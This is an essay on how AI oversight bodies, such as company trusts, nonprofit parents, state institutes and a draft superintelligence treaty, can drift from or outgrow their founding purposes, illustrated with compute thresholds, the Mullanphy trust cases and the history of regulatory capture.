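# Keeping long-lived AI oversight institutions faithful to their founding purpose

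## Oversight bodies, founding purposes and the two ways they fail

An AI oversight body is an institution meant to watch, test, license or restrain the development or use of artificial intelligence. Companies have built some into their own ownership structures, governments run others, and researchers have drafted treaties that would create more. Each begins with a document written with the AI of its time in mind. If the body still exists twenty years later, its staff will have to decide how to stay faithful to that document when the technology has changed beyond recognition. Trustees of old charities have faced much the same question for centuries. In answering it, judges have developed a large body of law on wills and endowments that people designing AI institutions can learn from.

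These bodies take four main forms. The first is a trust that holds shares carrying the right to choose a company's directors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects and removes a majority of its board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The second is a nonprofit that controls a company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint every director of OpenAI Group, the business behind ChatGPT, and replace them at any time. The third is a public institute or agency set up by a state, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which ministers founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and which tests advanced models. The fourth is a body that states create by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,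 2025) is a detailed proposal for one, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. The proposed Coalition Technical Body would police limits on AI training, under a council that at first consists of the United States and China.

More treaty drafts may follow soon. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that in November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for international oversight and asked countries to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year. That deadline would leave little time to draft wording that may have to last for decades.

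The forms of oversight differ in how directly they deal with the technology. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would be present in the data centre and approve a large training run in writing before it began. Anthropic's trustees choose directors and leave decisions about the models to them, so the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trust still counts as an oversight body because a majority of directors can restrain a company if they want to, but its faithfulness to its purpose will show almost entirely in the directors it picks, rather than in technical decisions of its own.

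### What a founding instrument contains

A founding instrument is the charter, trust deed, statute or treaty that creates a body and states its purpose. Much of it covers who sits on the board, who pays and who may amend the text. The parts to look for when judging faithfulness are the object, the means and the powers. The object is the end the body exists to serve. The means are the activities, tools and thresholds the founders prescribed for serving it. The powers are what the body may lawfully do to others, such as demanding records, refusing permission or dismissing a director.

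The draft treaty contains all of these in unusual detail. Its object is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, before they can do so safely. Its means are mostly numerical limits on computing power. Scher and colleagues measure training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. They would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. The technical body's powers would include ordering a pause in training, maintaining a list of permitted techniques, and exempting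 safe uses such as self-driving cars.

Drafters cannot always separate purpose from means. Under Article II of the same draft, the parties would assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's actual aim. This makes enforcement easier because inspectors don't have to prove intent. But it also ties the definition of the danger to the limits meant to prevent it, and a later official who thinks the limits are no longer right will have to separate them from that definition.

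Companies' governing documents are at the other extreme. Anthropic's stated public benefit purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Each company combines a very broad purpose with a specific power over directors, but the public descriptions include little about how that power should be used to serve the purpose. Outsiders also cannot always read the full documents. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing Anthropic's trust is not public.

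A hypothetical example helps show how an oversight body's parts can diverge. Suppose a statute creates a Licensing Board whose object is to protect the public from catastrophic harm by advanced AI. Its means is a licence, which a developer must obtain before training any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Board can inspect developers, refuse or withdraw licences, and stop training runs. Its income is the fees that licence holders pay.

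### The vocabulary of trusts

A trust arises when its founder, called the settlor, hands property to trustees, who must use it as the settlor directed and not for themselves. In most trusts the settlor also names beneficiaries, such as children or a widow, who gain from the trust and can police it by taking the trustees to court if they misbehave.

A trust for a purpose has no beneficiary who can enforce it. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, at the start of the nineteenth century, an English court insisted that a non-charitable trust must have someone in whose favour a judge can order the trustees to perform. Charitable trusts, in which trustees hold property for a purpose the law recognises as charitable, are the exception. English judges traditionally sorted these purposes into the relief of poverty, education, religion, and other purposes beneficial to the community. If the trustees stray,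 the attorney general, a government's chief law officer, sues on the public's behalf. Charitable trusts are also exempt from the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a private settlor can tie property up, so a charitable purpose can in principle bind trustees for ever.

A purpose trust, in the narrower sense lawyers usually intend, serves a stated purpose that is not charitable and has no named beneficiaries. Traditional English law refuses to enforce most of these trusts. George Bernard Shaw left money to develop a new forty-letter alphabet, but the gift failed in 1957 because the judge held that the purpose was not charitable. The old exceptions are narrow, such as the upkeep of a grave or, in an 1889 case, the care of the dead man's horses and hounds for fifty years. Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Delaware and some other jurisdictions have since passed statutes that allow purpose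 trusts. The offshore statutes typically address the English judges' concern that nobody could enforce such a trust by requiring the settlor to name an enforcer, a person with the legal right to go to court when the trustees depart from the purpose.

Both company forms draw on this law. Anthropic's trust is a Delaware purpose trust. The company itself and groups of stockholders with large, long-standing holdings can enforce it, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who helped draft the trust. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, although it has directors rather than trustees. OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it restructured in 2025.

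Public agencies and treaty bodies have no settlor in the strict sense. A legislature or a group of states takes the founder's place, and the comparison with charity is weaker because a legislature does not die and can later amend the statute. But its members change, and a parliament that inherits the Licensing Board may care no more about it than a great-grandchild cares about a family endowment. In practice, the Board's officials will have to work from an old text for long stretches while the legislature attends to other matters.

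### Drift and obsolescence

An oversight body can lose its purpose through drift, moving away from its object without anyone openly deciding to change it. The Licensing Board might drift like this. Its income depends on licence holders, so its managers come to think of them as clients. It hires engineers from the firms because nobody else understands the models. Inspections get shorter, conditions get lighter and exemptions become routine, each for a sensible reason. No member ever votes to stop protecting the public, but after fifteen years the Board mainly issues certificates for firms to show their customers. If the legislature had instead debated the matter and repealed the object, that would have been a change of purpose, perhaps a bad one, but not drift.

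Obsolescence is the opposite failure, in which the body still follows its instrument but doing so no longer serves the object. This can happen to the Board even if its officials are incorruptible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in the year of the statute would take one eighty-first of that after four years and about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP after ten, nearly sixty thousand times below the licensing line. The Board would still license every run above 10²⁶ FLOP, but developers could lawfully train, without a licence, models as capable as those that worried the legislature.

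The natural protections against drift and obsolescence conflict. Founders who fear drift write precise rules, put the threshold in the statute, make amendment hard and give officials little discretion. Any journalist can then check whether a run of 10²⁶ FLOP had a licence, but an honest Board can't lower the threshold in year four, when it should. Founders who fear obsolescence let the Board set the threshold wherever the body's purpose requires. The Board can then keep up with technical change, but it can also raise the threshold a little every year, attaching a technical memorandum each time. A critic who suspects capture has to rebut the memoranda instead of pointing to a number. Some of the increases may even be right, because the first threshold may have been too cautious, so outsiders may be unable to distinguish adaptation from drift for years.

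Drafters face a similar choice when wording the institution's purpose. A purpose as broad as the benefit of humanity will almost never become obsolete, but its breadth also makes it almost impossible to prove that a board has abandoned it. A purpose limited to enforcing a 10²⁴ FLOP threshold would be easy to check but would soon become pointless.

Founders can weaken this tendency by making an institution's purpose hard to change and its methods easier to change. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement. The head of their technical body could change the FLOP thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. This would allow a quick response in an emergency without letting an official quietly rewrite the treaty. The drawback is that if either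 government objects, the old threshold returns after thirty days, however outdated it is.

A body can fail in both ways at once. Firms that have grown comfortable with a useless threshold have every reason to insist that the founders' wording must not change, and a Board that listens to them will be both drifting from its purpose and obsolete.

### Why AI makes the problem hard

Founders of an AI body may have reason to use technical terms that will become outdated. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do rather than how much computation went into it, but they settle for FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas operations are fairly easy to define and count. A FLOP count becomes a less accurate proxy for danger as training becomes more efficient. The treaty's banning line is a hundred times higher than its monitoring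 line. If training efficiency triples each year, a model as capable as one trained today at the banning line would fall below the monitoring line in a little over four years.

The draft would ban much AI research for this reason, and the thresholds would become outdated more slowly if the ban held. The threefold figure is also an average of past progress, which may not continue, and it hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold on its own. They think a future leap might come with little warning, and they concede that a new method needing few AI chips would probably force the parties to update the agreement. Inspection tools can also become outdated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists better algorithms and distributed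 training, in which a developer spreads one training run over many sites, as advances that could make verification much harder.

Money adds to the pressure to drift. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the largest in history, and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A company of that size can hire an agency's best engineers and contest the agency's decisions indefinitely. It also answers to new shareholders, whose demand for profits is likely to test the commitment the company made at its founding, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

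A nonprofit parent has a financial stake in the company it oversees. The OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were valued at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026); it gave away about $41 million in grants that year. OpenAI says the stake aligns incentives, since the Foundation will have more to spend on its mission as the company grows. That is true as long as safety and growth don't conflict. But an overseer exists for the cases where they do, and in those cases directors who voted for safety would be voting to shrink the Foundation's own endowment.

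Scher and colleagues think a halt on superintelligence might have to last for decades. They would lift it only under conditions such as years of demonstrated success in alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They also allow that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, so founders cannot be sure how long they are drafting for. Anthropic, too, has made arrangements for the time after most of its co-founders have gone, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to a company filing quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The head of the proposed treaty body would serve four years, renewable once. A thirty-year halt would therefore need at least four heads, and the last might never have met anyone who helped choose the figure of 10²⁴.

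## What counts as faithful: the wording, the aim, or what the founders would now want

Officials who never met the founders can try to be faithful to the words of the founding document, to the aim behind them, or to what the founders would choose if they knew the present facts. In quiet years all three lead to the same decisions, so officials only have to choose among them when circumstances change and the decisions differ. Disputes over whether an institution has betrayed its purpose are often about which kind of faithfulness it owed.

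The Licensing Board shows how far a statute's wording can diverge from its aim. Suppose its statute, passed in 2026, states both its aim and its means in one sentence, "to prevent catastrophic harm from AI by licensing training runs above 10²⁶ operations". At the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, by 2040 a developer could match a 2026 model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 2 × 10¹⁹, nearly five million times fewer. A single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it could complete that training in about six hours. Society may have better defences by then, but assume that models of that ability are still dangerous.

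### Keeping to the wording

An official who follows the text keeps licensing runs above 10²⁶ operations and leaves everything else alone. She can tell the legislature every year that the number is out of date, and probably should, but she has no right to enforce a different one until the legislature changes it.

The case for keeping to the wording is stronger than it first looks. Some rules work only if people follow them to the letter. The online casebook *Constitutional Law* gives the example of treason, for which the US Constitution requires two witnesses. Even if people disagree about what counts as a witness, the required number is clear. A threshold can also be part of a political bargain. Some legislators may have voted for the Board only because a threshold of 10²⁶ operations spared universities and small companies. For them, the figure limited how much they would give up for the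 Board's purpose. If the Board lowers the threshold to serve that purpose, it gives one side something that side failed to win in 2026.

The obvious objection to following the wording is that it becomes obsolete, but it can also become unclear. A developer might train twenty small models and merge them, or use an old model to write training data for a new one. Officials then have to decide whether that is one training run or several, and whether the old model's computation counts toward the threshold. The drafters of 2026 didn't answer these questions, so even a strict textualist will have to look beyond the wording, most likely by asking what the threshold was for.

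### Keeping to the object

On the second reading, the aim stays fixed and officials may adjust the means. Lawyers call the general approach purposive interpretation. A judge asks what problem the legislature set out to solve and reads unclear words in the way that solves it.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained why this can count as fidelity rather than revision. A father who tells his children not to treat people unfairly has some examples in mind, but he doesn't mean only those examples, and the children might one day persuade him that he was wrong about one of them. In Dworkin's terms, he has given them the concept of fairness, not his own conception of it (his particular view of what fairness requires). "Catastrophic harm" in the Board's statute works in much the same way, and can cover kinds of harm that nobody thought of in 2026. "10²⁶" is much harder to read that way, because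 drafters who write down a number have chosen to give a conception.

Lawrence Lessig's *Fidelity in Translation* (1993) examines ten examples in which the accepted reading of the US Constitution changed although nobody had amended the relevant text, and argues that the changes may be best understood as efforts to stay faithful. His model is the translator, who has to change the words to keep the meaning. Thapar and Masterman, reviewing Lessig's later book on the subject, describe the method as "two-step originalism", in which the judge first works out what a phrase originally meant and then adapts it to the modern situation. Wiretapping is an example. When the drafters wrote the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, an official could hardly listen to a private conversation at home without trespassing or lurking at the window, so they had little reason to say whether they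 were protecting property or privacy. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court declined to translate the protection and held that it did not cover wiretaps, since federal agents had not entered anyone's house. The Court changed course in 1967.

The Board's first step is to ask what the threshold of 10²⁶ operations meant in 2026. It meant at least two things: it covered models of a certain ability, and it covered only the handful of companies that could afford runs of that size. To keep covering models of the same ability, the Board would have to lower the threshold to about 2 × 10¹⁹. It would probably have to raise the threshold to keep regulating only the biggest developers, because the largest runs have tended to grow. Both readings are defensible, but the statute names catastrophic harm as its object, which favours the lower figure. If the drafters had written only the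 licensing rule, the Board would have little basis for choosing.

Following the object down to 2 × 10¹⁹ creates a different problem, because almost everyone who owned a good chip would then need a licence. The Board would have to inspect millions of machines, or stop regulating training and instead control how people use finished models, which it has no legal power to do. Lessig found a similar problem in the history of the Supreme Court. As Balkin (2020) summarises Lessig's later book, justices give up a translation that preserves the text's meaning when it conflicts with their "fidelity to role", their duty to act as a court of law. A Board that searched homes for graphics cards might be right about what the object required, but it would no longer be acting as a licensing authority, and the public would have good grounds to complain. The object reading therefore has to be limited by the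 Board's powers.

Whoever is allowed to restate the aim can also restate it to suit themselves. In the abstract of his review, *Translating the Constitution* (2019), Balkin calls Lessig a purposivist who is "not really a textualist at all" and who spends relatively little time parsing the Constitution's words. This approach depends heavily on the translator's honesty. If the Board's managers had grown friendly with licence holders, they could argue that 10²⁶ always meant "the few largest runs", raise it a hundredfold, and call this fidelity.

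### What the founders would choose now

The third reading allows the object to change as well. The idea is at least as old as Aristotle, who wrote that when a general law fits an unforeseen case badly, the judge should decide as the lawgiver would have if present. This reading is attractive because founders can be wrong about ends as well as means. Suppose that by 2040 the licences have delayed AI systems that could have stopped a pandemic. The founders might then have preferred a Board that weighed the catastrophes AI prevents against the ones it causes. An official tied to the object of 2026 can't take that into account, even if it has become obvious.

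The question of what the founders would now want may have no answer. The Board's founders are several hundred legislators who voted for it for different reasons. Even with a single founder, somebody would have to decide whether to update only her knowledge or her values too. If she knows the facts of 2040 but keeps the values of 2026, she may reach conclusions that nobody alive would accept. If her values change along with everyone else's, the officials imagining her wishes end up attributing their own to her. One member of the Board could sincerely believe that the founders would lower the threshold and another that they would abolish the licence, and no record from 2026 could prove either wrong. Asking what the founders would now want seems the weakest of the readings as a rule for officials, because an outsider would find it so hard to catch anyone abusing it.

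### Bryan Mullanphy's travellers

Missouri's judges had to consider these questions when interpreting one sentence in a will. Bryan Mullanphy, a rich former judge and mayor of St. Louis, left a third of his property to the city in trust for the relief of poor emigrants and travellers "on their way, bona fide, to settle in the west". He signed the will in August 1849, when the California gold rush was at its height and St. Louis was where people bought supplies for the overland trails. Many travellers were stranded there without money during a cholera epidemic, and one boat landed 340 people in a day.

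Mullanphy died in 1851. His sisters' families challenged the gift, and the city did not begin to run the fund until 1860. The problem soon changed, because the Civil War interrupted migration through St. Louis and the new railways afterwards carried people west by other routes.

In 1916 the city asked the courts to let it spend the surplus on poor travellers in general. The trial judge agreed, but the state's Supreme Court did not. Judge Williams (1920), in *City of St. Louis v. McAllister*, pointed out that some emigrants still came, so the purpose had not wholly failed. He also distrusted the evidence of decline. The fund had helped about 1,500 people a year between 1870 and 1896, then between 68 and 411 a year until 1915. But its managers had stopped sending someone to meet the trains at the station at about the time the numbers fell from 1,791 people in 1895 to 387 in 1896. They resumed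 only in 1915, when the First World War had almost stopped emigration. Williams therefore could not tell how much of the decline was due to less need and how much to the managers no longer looking for emigrants to help.

The same confusion could easily arise at the Licensing Board. If applications stop coming in, the legislature should check whether inspectors still visit data centres before it decides that licences are no longer useful.

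The fund's managers widened their work anyway, and in 1920, the year of Williams's ruling, they began helping anyone in need, whichever way the person was travelling. In the next case to test the purpose, descendants of Mullanphy's sisters sued to end the trust, by then worth about a million dollars. They argued that he had cared only about settlers, that settlers no longer existed, and that the money should therefore come to them.

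The judges in *Thatcher v. St. Louis* (1934) drew on all three kinds of fidelity in rejecting the claim. They first found that the purpose had not failed even on a strict reading of the wording, because the centre of the American population was still moving west and poor people were still passing through St. Louis to new homes, now in Model T Fords. Those people kept the first claim on the income but did not need all of it, so the judges looked for Mullanphy's aim in "the problem he sought to solve". They concluded that he had wanted to relieve distress in his own city and that the westward direction of travel was a historical accident. The surplus could therefore go to any deserving poor traveller in St. Louis.

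In their last step, the judges came closer to asking what Mullanphy would have wanted. The trial court had also allowed the fund to build a headquarters with lodgings and hospital beds. The higher court struck this out as beyond his "probable intent", reasoning that the city already had offices and hospitals and that he would have wanted the income spent on travellers.

The outcome was sensible and let the fund keep working without giving up its original beneficiaries. The reasoning about Mullanphy's wishes was weaker than the rest. According to the City of St. Louis' *Mayor Mullanphy, Bryan*, he was anxious to help poor people without making paupers of them. He paid one widow to look after his cow and let her have the milk. On that evidence, a judge could just as well have decided that he would want travellers to earn their relief, perhaps by working for their keep in a lodging house.

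Even the wording of the will is less certain than it seems. The court's opinions of 1860 and 1920 quote it as "emigrants", but the 1934 opinion has "immigrants". An Ohio farmer on his way to Oregon was an emigrant but not an immigrant. The will also mentions travellers, so the slip made no practical difference.

### The level-of-generality problem

The heirs and the court disagreed mostly about how broadly to describe the gift. It would be accurate to say that Mullanphy wanted to help farmers take up land in the West, to help people move west, to relieve travellers stranded in St. Louis, to protect St. Louis from disease and expense, or to relieve poverty, since all of these describe the same sentence. Under the first description, the trust ended when the government ran out of public land to give away, as the heirs argued, while under the last, the city could have spent the money on almost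 any poor person anywhere.

Lawyers call this the level-of-generality problem. Appealing to the aim doesn't solve it, because the dispute is over which aim. The judges of 1934 had good reasons, based on conditions in 1849, for choosing stranded travellers. But they also said that Mullanphy's gift was primarily in aid of St. Louis and its people, which would support spending on sewers or clinics about as well as on travellers. In 1860 Judge Scott had given the city's benefit less weight, mentioning its commerce and reputation only to show that St. Louis could lawfully act as trustee. Judges who apply cy-près look for a "general charitable intent", but they still have to decide how general it was.

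Founders also choose how broadly to state the purpose. If it is too narrow it may become obsolete, and if it is too broad it may not rule anything out. A rough test for breadth is to look for a decision that the board might want to make but the purpose forbids. Such a decision is easy to find if the purpose is "license every run above 10²⁶ operations". It is still possible to find one for "prevent catastrophic harm from AI", since the board couldn't spend its budget on laptops for schools or approve a run that its own staff expected to end in disaster. It is very hard to find one for "benefit humanity". An AI company can defend releasing a model or withholding it, and speeding up or pausing, as good for humanity, and its leaders may well believe this.

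### How OpenAI and Anthropic reworded their purposes

Both companies have moved towards broader wording. Under its original certificate of incorporation, dated December 2015, OpenAI's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. OpenAI would seek to open-source the results for the public benefit "when applicable", and it would not exist for anyone's private gain. The certificate is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry.

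American charities also describe their mission every year on a tax return. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 and found these changes:

| Return for | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need for financial return; help the world build safe AI; share plans and capabilities openly |
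| 2018 | Drops the passage about working with a wider community and sharing openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Replaces advancing digital intelligence with building general-purpose AI; OpenAI will now develop and deploy safe AI itself |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cuts everything except the aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

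The last revision attracted the most attention. Ebrahim, in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, pointed out that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" as it turned towards profit. Fortune (2026) reported that the word had been in every previous return, but Willison's comparison shows that OpenAI added it only in 2022, although earlier versions did mention safe AI. The more serious loss may be the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been there since 2016 and ruled out letting the need to make money limit OpenAI's work.

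The binding text is the certificate, not the tax return, although Willison notes that the tax authorities can use the return to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) required the nonprofit to keep the mission then in its certificate and the new company to have an identical one. The returns are still useful as a yearly record of how OpenAI's managers chose to describe their purpose.

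OpenAI changed the wording of its stated purpose several times, but some of the changes are defensible if judged by its aim. If publishing the details of powerful models helps people misuse them, then openness was a means that had stopped serving humanity's benefit, and the words "when applicable" had left room for that from the start. Dropping the phrase about financial returns is harder to defend this way. Freedom from the need for returns protected the aim from the pressure that comes with raising billions of dollars, and that pressure had grown by 2024.

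Asking what the founders would want doesn't help when the founders disagree. OpenAI's 2017 form lists both Elon Musk and Sam Altman as directors, and Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI, accusing them of abandoning its mission. Both men are alive and know the present facts, so nobody has to imagine their views.

OpenAI has also redescribed its mission so that it can't expire. A company can finish building general-purpose AI, the aim given on OpenAI's returns from 2021. But in December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, OpenAI said it had "learned to think of the mission as a continuous objective". That leaves no point at which an outsider could ask whether OpenAI had done what it set out to do.

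Anthropic has changed its wording less. Willison (2026) also looked at the company's certificates, which Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware. In 2021 Anthropic's purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 has "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead, and the purpose quoted in the 2026 share prospectus is essentially the same. The newer wording probably better suits a company worried about catastrophe, since averting a disaster isn't obviously a cultural, social or technological improvement. But it also lets directors justify a sacrifice today by a gain decades away, and nobody can check at the time whether that gain will come.

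The directors have further room because the law requires them to balance this purpose against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls this "legal latitude". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. An outsider may struggle to tell whether the company has passed that test, because a board that took the profitable course could argue that the profits would pay for safety research, and that this was what the certificate meant by long-term benefit all along.

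## Drift: how a body leaves its purpose without deciding to

An institution can stop serving its purpose even if its founding document never changes. Social scientists have studied this drift in regulators, political parties and charities for more than a century. They have found several ways it happens, each of which leaves signs that outsiders can look for.

### Capture by the industry

An agency is captured when it comes to serve the firms it oversees. Capture usually begins with unequal stakes. A licence may be worth billions to one developer and almost nothing to any single member of the public, so the developer sends lawyers to every hearing while nobody comes to represent the public. Officials learn the technology from the firm's engineers, and some hope to work there one day. Once legislators have moved on, the firms may be the only ones left to defend the agency's budget.

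The classic case is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US Congress created in 1887 to curb abuses by the railways. Five years later Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek its abolition. The older such a commission got, he wrote, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952) that this had come true. In his account, the Commission's early supporters had lost interest, the railways had become its main political defenders, and it favoured the railways over truck and barge companies.

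Marver Bernstein generalized such histories into a life cycle in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), in which a commission starts out zealous and ends up protecting the industry. The economist George Stigler doubted that commissions start out zealous. He argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation themselves, to keep competitors out, and that it serves them from the start. If Stigler is right about a particular body, it hasn't drifted, and returning it to its founding purpose would achieve nothing.

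An outsider can count how often the body refuses an application or imposes a condition that costs a firm money, and track where senior staff go when they leave. Neither measure shows conclusively whether the industry has captured the body, since refusals also fall when firms comply better. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the government in the inquiry letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) why Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, could take a lobbying role at Anthropic and still chair ARIA, a public research agency. She called this a clear conflict of interest. The case shows how easily people move between government and AI companies, but it doesn't show that a regulator has been captured, because ARIA funds research and doesn't police anyone.

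Huntington's evidence suggests also checking who lobbies for the agency. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give more money and support to the American centre that tests its models, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A company might do that because it wants a competent tester or because it expects a friendly one, and we can't tell which from the request alone.

### Procedure and survival as ends

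Sociologists call it goal displacement when the means of serving a purpose become the purpose. Robert Michels described it in *Political Parties* (1911), a study mainly of Germany's Social Democrats. A party that wanted to overturn the social order needed full-time officials, newspapers and a treasury. The officials came to depend on their posts and grew wary of actions, such as a general strike, that might provoke the state into suppressing the party. They still made revolutionary speeches while acting to protect the organisation.

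Robert Merton found a smaller-scale version among clerks. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) he argued that large organisations need predictable behaviour, so they reward staff for following rules. The staff learn to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even when doing so defeats their purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials refused Balchen US citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years' continuous residence. An inspector at the Licensing Board would make the same mistake if she ignored an alarming model because its training had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. Displacement can produce obsolescence in this way, because staff who value a threshold for its own sake won't ask for a new one.

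Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes an agency that drifted mainly because it needed to survive. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency founded in 1933 to develop a poor region, faced hostile local interests. It won them over by handing its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to an organisation of better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation removes a threat by giving possible opponents a part in its decisions. The Authority gained local support, but its fertiliser programme favoured prosperous farmers, it gave up a policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs, and it opposed other federal agencies that were trying to help the rural poor.

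Judging from Selznick's case, drift may show in what a body gave up soon after somebody threatened it. A less dramatic sign is an annual report with counts of inspections and certificates but no estimate of whether the danger has changed.

The temptation is already visible in Britain. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) suggest ways for the AI Security Institute to stay relevant now that its early access to new models is less certain, such as helping to build up Britain's industry of private AI testers. That might be useful, and they say it would need a "conscious political decision" to widen the institute's mandate. A body that made the same move quietly, to keep its staff busy, would be drifting in the way Michels described.

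### Dependence on a funder

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that organisations respond most to whoever controls a resource they can't do without. A funder can influence decisions without giving orders, because managers work out which decisions would put the money at risk and find those harder to take.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, was funded by fees from those banks, and a bank could leave for another regulator by changing its charter. Washington Mutual provided 12 to 15% of the Office's revenue. In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a US Senate subcommittee reported that the Office's examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but that their superiors had not forced it to fix its lending. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress then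 abolished the Office. The Licensing Board is also funded by fees from those it oversees, and if three developers paid most of them, it would have the same reason to hesitate to act against them. An outsider should ask what share of the fees comes from the largest payer, and whether enforcement softens when that payer threatens to leave.

Britain's institute takes no fees from developers, but it depends on them for access to their models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its founding document, acknowledged this dependence and relied on the companies to grant access voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute still has no legal power to demand a model. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute took 17 days to regain access.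 Nothing suggests that it softened a finding to do so. But its directors now know that a foreign government and a few companies can stop much of its work.

### One appointment after another

A body can also change simply because its members are replaced. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested this in 1961, using an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People judging alone said it moved about four inches. The experimenters put newcomers in groups with accomplices who said about sixteen inches, then replaced the members one at a time. Estimates stayed inflated for several rounds of replacement after the last accomplice left, but each round brought them a little closer to what people reported when alone.

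Such losses compound. If each generation of members keeps a share *r* of the priorities it inherited, then *rⁿ* remains after *n* generations. At 95%, no generation would notice much difference from its predecessor, but only about 60% of the founders' priorities would remain after ten generations, which is forty years of four-year terms. At 99%, about 90% would remain, and at 90%, about 35%.

The calculation assumes that newcomers learn the purpose from their predecessors and that every loss is permanent. If each generation went back to the founding instrument and kept 95% of that, the losses wouldn't accumulate. Random differences between members would also partly cancel out, but differences add up if whoever makes the appointments keeps favouring the same kind of candidate. The other forms of drift make this more likely, because a board that has grown close to the industry will tend to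 recommend successors the industry likes. Formal roles may help preserve the purpose. When Lynne Zucker repeated the light experiment in 1977, the inherited estimates lasted much longer if she told participants that they belonged to an organisation and that one of them held an office in it.

Drift becomes visible when the kind of person appointed changes, especially if candidates with experience of the original problem disappear. Henry Ford II made a similar complaint when he left the Ford Foundation's board in 1976, and Anthropic's trust has already replaced several of its first trustees. The American testing centre has had trouble keeping a director long enough to pass a purpose on. According to ABC News, its director was hired and fired within days in April 2026. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months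 and that the head of the centre's parent agency took over as acting director. In Britain, by contrast, Jade Leung, who played a leading role in setting up the AI Security Institute, became its vice-chair when she gave up her full-time post there (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

### Bureaucratic and coalitional drift

Political scientists also classify drift by who causes it. In bureaucratic drift, officials depart from what the lawmakers who created the agency wanted. In coalitional drift, those lawmakers lose power and their successors want something else.

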